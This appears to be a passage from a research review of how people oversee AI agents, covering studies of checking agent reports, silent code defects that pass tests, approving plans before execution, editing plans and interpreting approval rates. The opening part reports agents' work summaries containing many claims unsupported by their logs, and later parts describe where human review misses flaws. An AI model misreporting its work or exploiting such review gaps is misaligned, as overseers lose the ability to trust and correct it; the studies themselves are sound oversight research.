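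A separate AI model could check each claim against the log, but it would have to be reliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, for this. In a sample of 99 claims, a person reading the same logs judged 63 unsupported, and the model had accepted 37 of those. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions about how often the reports were false. A stronger model might do better, but a designer would need to test it before showing its verdicts as green ticks.

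### Passed tests and silent defects

A tick can also mislead reviewers when it is accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made the supplied tests fail and was explained in a comment. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which the tests didn't detect. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

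They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). They left the other 43 in the code, and for 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far people got with each defect.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
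| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more defects without following this sequence. The largest drop came between the first two stages, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. To find the defect by testing, a programmer had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total was zero. A checklist item such as "Have you tested the result?" would therefore help little, because nearly everyone could truthfully tick it. Software inspectors had already found this weakness in general questions.

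People were about as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 out of 5 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. People used the thoroughness scale differently, so a rating was useful mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings.

After three tasks, the programmers saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they were better at recognising the defects. Practice may have contributed to the improvement. Programmers rarely get this kind of feedback in ordinary work.

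Everyone used the same screen, so the experiment cannot show which format is best. It does show a limit on what a display can do with the agent's records. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, a graph of a coding agent's actions with errors in red. One user traced a problem to a command whose argument list was too long, a failure recorded in the log. Code that ignores refunds runs without an error message, so software that colours only recorded failures would not mark it.

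### Taking part or reviewing afterwards

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that meaningful oversight requires people to take part while the agent is working, rather than better review of the finished work. Its agent, PISTA, works in Microsoft Excel and pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees an explanation, the formula and the cells involved, and can ask a question, change the step or try an alternative. The agent ran on Gemini 3.0 Flash, with a smaller model suggesting questions.

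Sixteen people did one financial task with PISTA and another with a plain agent, which made all its changes at once and wrote a summary.

| | PISTA | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.4 | 2.9 |

PISTA's users explained the agent's work in significantly more detail and felt more in control, but they completed about the same share of the task. The small difference in problems found is weak evidence that they noticed more, and the count includes problems that the software pointed out. The researchers didn't plant a fixed set of errors, so nobody knows how many each person missed. The claim that users caught errors that later review would have missed is based largely on what they said in interviews.

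The design can't separate the effect of taking part in the agent's work from the effect of seeing more information. Users of the plain agent didn't get step-by-step explanations, a list of formulas, or PISTA's suggestions about what to question. A fair test would give both groups the same steps and explanations, but the agent would wait for approval in one group and finish before users reviewed its work in the other.

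Another experiment came closer to isolating the effect of timing. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. People confirmed the work either at several points during the task or only at the end. In both cases, they could click through the agent's steps to find its first mistake, and the agent then redid everything from that step on.

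The checkpoints came from a mathematical model. For each possible checkpoint, it summed the time needed to confirm the work so far and the expected time to find any mistake and redo the work. It then worked backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total time.

Checking along the way cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. It saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early but only 2% when the mistake came in the middle, and it took 4.5% longer when the mistake came late. This is good evidence that early checks save rework. The experiment measured how long people took, not how many mistakes they missed, so it doesn't show that people notice more when they take part.

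People can watch an agent work and still miss what it does. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched a web agent's written plan beside its live browser. Eight said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Approving one step at a time can also hide a problem with the whole plan, as it did for the pilot who planned his route leg by leg. PISTA may also make some people less careful. One user trusted it more and so felt less need to be thorough.

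People may also decline to take part. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely can defeat the purpose of using one. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier research found that developers rarely monitored coding agents live and relied more on reviewing the work afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who took part in other ways, by setting up agents in advance to prevent particular mistakes and revising plans with them before any work began.

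Checking early can save time, and explaining each step can help people understand the work, but none of these experiments shows that people catch more errors by taking part in a run than through a well-designed review of the same information afterwards.

### What better agents would change

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are old models, and current agents would make fewer of the mistakes in the Magentic-UI studies. The programming experiment depends less on the quality of the model, because the researchers chose the defects. It suggests what may happen when current agents produce silent defects, but doesn't show how often they do.

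If an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, only 35% of its runs (0.9¹⁰) will be free of errors. At 99% per step, 90% of runs will be. The table shows what would happen if reviewers kept missing 46% of flawed results, as they did with both displays in the third Magentic-UI study.

| Steps done correctly | Steps per task | Flawed runs (of 100) | Flawed runs accepted |
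|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 65 | 30 |
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 99% | 100 | 63 | 29 |

If tasks stay the same length, the better agent leaves fewer undetected errors even if reviewers stop noticing any, because only ten runs in 100 would have errors. But people tend to give better agents longer tasks. The last row shows that this could cancel the whole improvement, and reviewers would have ten times as many steps to check.

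Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer. In the programming experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks. It is consistent with the researchers' earlier interviews, in which one person said he stopped examining an AI's work once he knew it was doing a good job.

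Fewer errors would also make frequent checkpoints harder to justify, because in Zhou and Roy's model an agent should stop for confirmation less often as each step becomes more reliable. That rule is sensible if a mistake only wastes the time needed to redo the work. But a late check can't undo the harm from wrongly deleting records or sending a payment, so an agent should still stop before such steps, however reliable it has become.

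## AI plans reviewed before approval

When an agent stops before deleting records or sending a payment, the user can prevent harm only if she notices that something is wrong. Before the agent starts, she has no screenshots or results to check its plan against. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans and whether letting them edit the plans before execution helps.

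### Equal trust in flawed and sound plans

The 248 participants used an AI assistant, which ran on the early model GPT-3.5, for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each task and then turned each main step into one action, such as creating an alarm. About half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. About half of those who could edit the plan, and about half of those who couldn't, had to approve or correct each action while the assistant worked. The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

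Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. The trust figures below combine the two groups that couldn't edit plans, because both groups saw the same plans. The last column shows how often the assistant reached the right result when people could neither edit the plan nor intervene later.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | People who trusted the plan | Right result without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
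| Make two currency exchanges | Both exchanges in one step | 84% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | A step that implied the wrong action | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | A step that implied the wrong action | 94% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | None | 96% | 95% |
| Book return flights | None | 85% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 0, so people couldn't tell the two kinds of plan apart, and c was about 1.14, so they leaned strongly towards trust. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. If the risk made participants more suspicious, it should have helped them distrust the flawed plans.

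These figures make people's judgment look somewhat worse than it was. The study counted any trust in an imperfect plan as a mistake, but the credit card plan gave the right result 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is the clearest failure, because it never worked, but its flaw was specific to this assistant, which could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one of the two exchanges. A tutorial had explained this limit, but anyone who forgot it would see nothing wrong with the plan.

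The trip to Japan shows that approving a sound plan in advance doesn't ensure a correct result, because the assistant usually went on to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the user's request. Approving each action helped, but only 22–23% of people who did so ended with a correct result, compared with 3–6% of those who didn't.

He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because the plans looked plausible. Each was clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. No group saw the same plans with a less clear structure, so the study can't show whether the structure itself encouraged trust.

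### Edits that damaged good plans

Editing the plan did not reliably improve the match between people's trust and the plan's quality on any task, and it made the match worse on the alarm task. The researchers had expected editing to make people more critical, as debugging a program might.

Editing raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 out of 5 to between 2.3 and 2.4. The assistant then completed both exchanges for 10–13% of the people who could edit the plan and for none of the others. But editing made the three sound plans worse. The alarm plan declined most, and the share of correct alarms fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Across all six tasks, people who could edit the plans ended up with slightly worse ones.

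Part of this decline was inevitable, since a plan that already scores 5 out of 5 cannot improve. But the wrong alarms show that some of the damage mattered. People deleted steps more often (394 times) than they added them (183) or split them (126), so they may have removed details that looked unnecessary but that the assistant needed. The researchers also excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, which may hide some of the harm.

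People who edited plans were less confident about them. But low confidence was a poor sign that a plan was flawed, because across the whole study confidence was only weakly related to plan quality (a correlation of 0.14). It was much more closely related to how risky people thought the task was (−0.53). The money in the tasks was imaginary, and participants earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result, so people moving their own savings might read more carefully.

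### A question about assumptions and a "what if" question

Ghosh and colleagues tried to improve people's judgment by asking them questions about the plan. Their 214 participants reviewed plans for five writing tasks, each with a finished draft that followed the plan. GPT-4o wrote both in advance. The library notice in the first task was a warm-up with a four-step plan, and the other plans had six steps. Three of these contained flaws:

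- **A wrong step:** A plan for summarising reviews of an app told the AI to emphasise the positive comments, although many customers had complained.
- **A missing step:** A plan for summarising a council meeting had no step for listing follow-up actions, which the mayor needed.
- **Irrelevant steps:** A plan for telling a museum about new research on Anne Frank's death included steps on broad themes and on the importance of her diary.

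One group chose at least one step and identified an assumption behind it, either from a short list or in their own words. A second group chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers compared that feedback with the known flaws.

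In the shop's server plan, a reviewer might say that "erase the old server" assumes the copy is complete, and then notice that no step checks this. She could also find this gap by asking a "what if" question about the copying step.

The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed plans and the "what if" group the most. The gap, estimated from the test statistics, was probably between 15 and 20 percentage points. It was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who were given no question. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest sound plans, which suggests better judgment rather than just more suspicion, although none of the differences on sound plans was significant. These tests treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

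The assumptions question may have worked better partly because its answer options gave hints. For the last step of the council plan, one option was that executives do not need to know about action items. Anyone who read it could realise that the plan had left them out. The "what if" question had the same wording for every plan, and people could choose only from steps already on the page. A fairer test would include both questions without suggested answers. In a product, a model would have to write the options, and it might leave out a step that it had also missed in the plan.

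This experiment also differs from approving a plan in advance because participants had a finished draft, which doesn't exist before the agent starts work. In separate interviews with 12 people who used the same interface, five read the draft before the plan, and three used the plan mainly for reference. A reader could therefore notice that the app summary was too positive without studying the step that caused it.

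### A statistical model that reversed the ranking

The paper also reports a statistical model that seems to contradict its main result. The model adjusts for people's backgrounds and for repeated answers by the same person. In it, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback are less than half those of people without a question (odds ratio 0.45).

| Question | Rank by unadjusted accuracy | Accuracy reported by the model | Accuracy if the model predicts errors |
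|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| "What if" | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The researchers most likely coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. They don't report this, but the model's ranking is the exact reverse of the unadjusted one. People were also less accurate on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, yet the model's accuracy estimates are higher for the flawed plans. Everyone did all five tasks, so adjusting for differences between people shouldn't cause this reversal. In the appendix, the researchers interpret the assumptions group's low figure as a sign that this group made fewer mistakes.

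If the coding was backwards, the assumptions question more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question (1/0.45 = 2.2). The reported p-value of 0.002 would then indicate a clear benefit, which the simpler tests did not find. But the appendix also gives a p-value of 0.33 for the same comparison after correcting for the number of tests. By a rough calculation, the correction should have raised 0.002 only to about 0.01. The size of the effect is also doubtful. With the model's figures reversed, the assumptions group is 25 points more accurate than the "what if" group, about twice the gap that the unadjusted tests imply.

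There is fair evidence that the assumptions question worked better than the "what if" question in this experiment, but it's unclear whether it worked better than no question at all. Someone would have to rerun the analysis to settle this.

Which question people preferred is also less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that people found the "what if" question more helpful, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. People who answered both questions gave the highest helpfulness ratings, even though another group accepted fewer flawed plans. In the interviews, where people tried each question separately, six preferred the assumptions question and four the "what if" question.

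The best question may also depend on the kind of plan. In a writing task, the main danger is that the AI misunderstands what the reader needs, and a question about assumptions addresses this. In a server move, later steps may destroy data if an earlier one fails, so asking what would happen if a step failed could be more useful. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that "what if" questions may help more in fields such as programming when people check for unusual cases and failures, but they tested only writing.

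### A plan mode for spreadsheets

Programming agents such as Claude Code and Cursor now offer plan modes, in which the user and the agent agree on a plan before the agent changes anything. For *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built a similar mode for Microsoft Excel and compared it with an agent that started work immediately. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In plan mode, the agent first asked clarifying questions, such as what period a household budget should cover. It then showed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. Users could edit or reorder the steps in a panel, ask for changes in the chat, or run only the first few steps. Each of the 24 participants did one task with each agent. Half created a budget and a schedule, and the other half used supplied data to choose a holiday and a film.

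| Average per task | Plan mode | Immediate start |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 min | 8.8 min |
| Requests to refine the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Requirements given in answers to questions | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Requirements given after seeing the plan | 0.7 | – |
| Requirements given after seeing the spreadsheet | 1.3 | 3.1 |

People gave the agent far more information when answering its questions than after seeing its plan. They answered 88 of the 99 questions, and these answers supplied 44% of their requirements. Only about 8% of the requirements came after they saw the plan, perhaps partly because the questions had already covered most of what they wanted to say. Still, an agent could ask "Is there anything I must not delete?" before writing a plan, instead of relying on the user to notice a dangerous step later.

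Most people preferred plan mode, especially for creating spreadsheets. But the spreadsheets made with and without it had similar features, and people were about equally satisfied with them (22 of 24 with plan mode and 23 of 24 without). Nine people who gave many requirements at the start enjoyed the immediate agent more. Others said that plan mode made it harder to work by trying something and changing it.

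Fourteen participants spoke positively about being able to edit or rearrange the steps, but only two edited the plan in its panel. Kumar and colleagues regard the feeling of control as a benefit in itself. That feeling could also reassure people who haven't checked the plan, though the study didn't test this.

Of the 24 participants, 10 changed the first plan and 14 (58%) accepted it as written. Kumar and colleagues suggest that automation bias may have contributed to this acceptance, because the agent chose both the questions and the steps. That is possible, but the plans had no planted flaws, so a participant who had just told the agent what she wanted could have read the plan carefully and found nothing to change.

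The comparison also can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the questions, because no group had one without the other. Plan mode's longer tutorial may have influenced people's ratings as well. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since released the feature in Excel.

### Repairing a plan with words or on a graph

A reviewer who finds a flaw in a plan still has to get it fixed. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, studied how users do this with AMBIPOM, a tool that shows a plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for a specialised AI agent, such as one that searches the web or does arithmetic, and the arrows show which results each agent needs. Users can type the changes they want in a chat panel beside the graph.

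Thirteen people from a research lab each received eight initial plans that could contain errors. One task was to find the distance between the birthplaces of two sports stars. For half of the tasks, participants used a basic version of the editor that let them edit single boxes and arrows by hand or describe a change to the whole plan. The full version also let them describe a change to a selected part, or merge and split boxes, with the AI's help if they wanted it.

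The basic version led to slightly better plans, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The extra tools let people describe a change to part of the plan, which reduced the number of messages they needed, and merge or split boxes, which took less mental effort than making the same changes by hand. Both versions offered text and a graph, so the study can't show which format is better for finding errors.

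Most people combined the two, typically describing a broad change in words and then correcting details on the graph. They felt that editing by hand gave them the most control but took the most effort, and that asking the AI to revise the whole plan was easy but risky. People did most of the diagnosis themselves, since 169 of their 178 messages told the AI what to change and only nine described a problem and left the solution to the AI.

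Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix. Participants also checked less as their sessions went on. At first they examined intermediate results, but later they accepted answers that seemed reasonable. Their trust in the AI's editing tools grew over the same period. The researchers attribute the decline in checking to fatigue, which is plausible since the study took 70 to 171 minutes per person.

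He, Kim and colleagues also tested how well the AI carries out a correct instruction. They took 50 working plans for school mathematics problems, broke each in several known ways and told a model how to repair it. The model rewrote either the whole plan or only the flawed part. The table shows how often the repaired plans gave the right answer.

| Repair needed | Whole plan rewritten | Part rewritten without seeing the rest | Part rewritten with the whole plan in view |
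|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Correct a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |

Rewriting one part of the plan worked well when only the description of a step was wrong, but usually failed when the plan needed a new step. The model couldn't change the connections between the rewritten part and the rest of the plan in these tests, but letting it do so didn't help. The success rate for adding a step stayed at 13% when the model couldn't see the rest of the plan, and fell from 38% to 21% when it could. Rewriting the whole plan was more reliable than participants feared, altering on average less than 3% of the steps that should have stayed the same. However, the instructions in this test identified the exact steps to change, and users' requests may be vaguer.

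The most important result for a reviewer is that asking for a missing step doesn't guarantee a working plan. If the shop's manager tells the agent to add a check before erasing the old server, she should read the new version before approving it. The agent might put the check in the right place but still have the plan erase the server if the check fails. A list of changes would make this second review quicker, but she would also have to look at the steps that depend on the new one.

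### What an approval rate can't show

Companies that offer AI agents can easily count how often users approve plans or requests for permission. Users may be right to approve nearly everything if nearly every plan is sound, so a very high approval rate doesn't prove that they click without reading.

In He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment, participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted 87% of them, whether flawed or sound. If 13% of an agent's plans were flawed, a perfect reviewer would approve 87%, the same rate as a reviewer who, like these participants, caught only about one flawed plan in eight.

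Users may also have done much of their checking before they approve a plan. In the spreadsheet study, people shaped the plan by answering questions, so they may have accepted it unchanged because it already matched what they wanted. Other users may approve a plan quickly because they intend to check the result and can easily undo it. Approval rates for permission requests are even harder to interpret, since an agent may ask many times to read harmless files and only once to delete something. A user who approves all the harmless requests and refuses the deletion still has an approval rate close to 100%.

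A low approval rate or a high number of edits doesn't prove that reviewers are careful. Many participants in the plan-then-execute study changed plans that had no errors, and some of those changes made the results worse.

Changes over time are ambiguous too. If a user approves more plans towards the end of the day, she may be tired, like the people in AMBIPOM who stopped checking intermediate results, or the agent may have learned what she wants and started to write better plans. The time she spends on each plan would help a little to tell these explanations apart, although an expert can sometimes judge a familiar plan in seconds.

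A company could test whether users notice flaws by occasionally showing them a plan with a known flaw and stopping the agent before it acts on their approval. Users would have to agree to such tests in advance, and the flaws would have to resemble the agent's real errors. A simpler method is to have independent reviewers later judge which plans were sound and which were flawed, then compare how often users approved each kind. The reviewers should examine approved plans as well as rejected ones, because otherwise they would never see the flaws that users missed.
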